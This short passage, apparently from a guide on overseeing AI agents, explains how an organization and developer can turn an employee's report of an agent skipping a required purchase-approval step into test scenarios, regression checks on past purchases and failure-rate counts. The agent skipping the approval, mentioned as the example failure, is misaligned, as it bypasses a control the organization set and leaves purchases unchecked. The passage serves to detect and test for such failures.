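An organization and a developer can combine several of these methods. Suppose an employee notices that an agent has skipped the old approval step, and reports both the failure and the rule that requires the step. The developer can turn the report into a test scenario, run it with each new model, and ask other customers whether they have similar steps. The organization can save 50 past purchases that needed the approval and test the agent on them after every update. It can then count how often the agent handles such purchases, so that it can calculate a rate for any later failures. Most of this work takes fairly little effort, but none of it will start unless the employee notices the missing approval.
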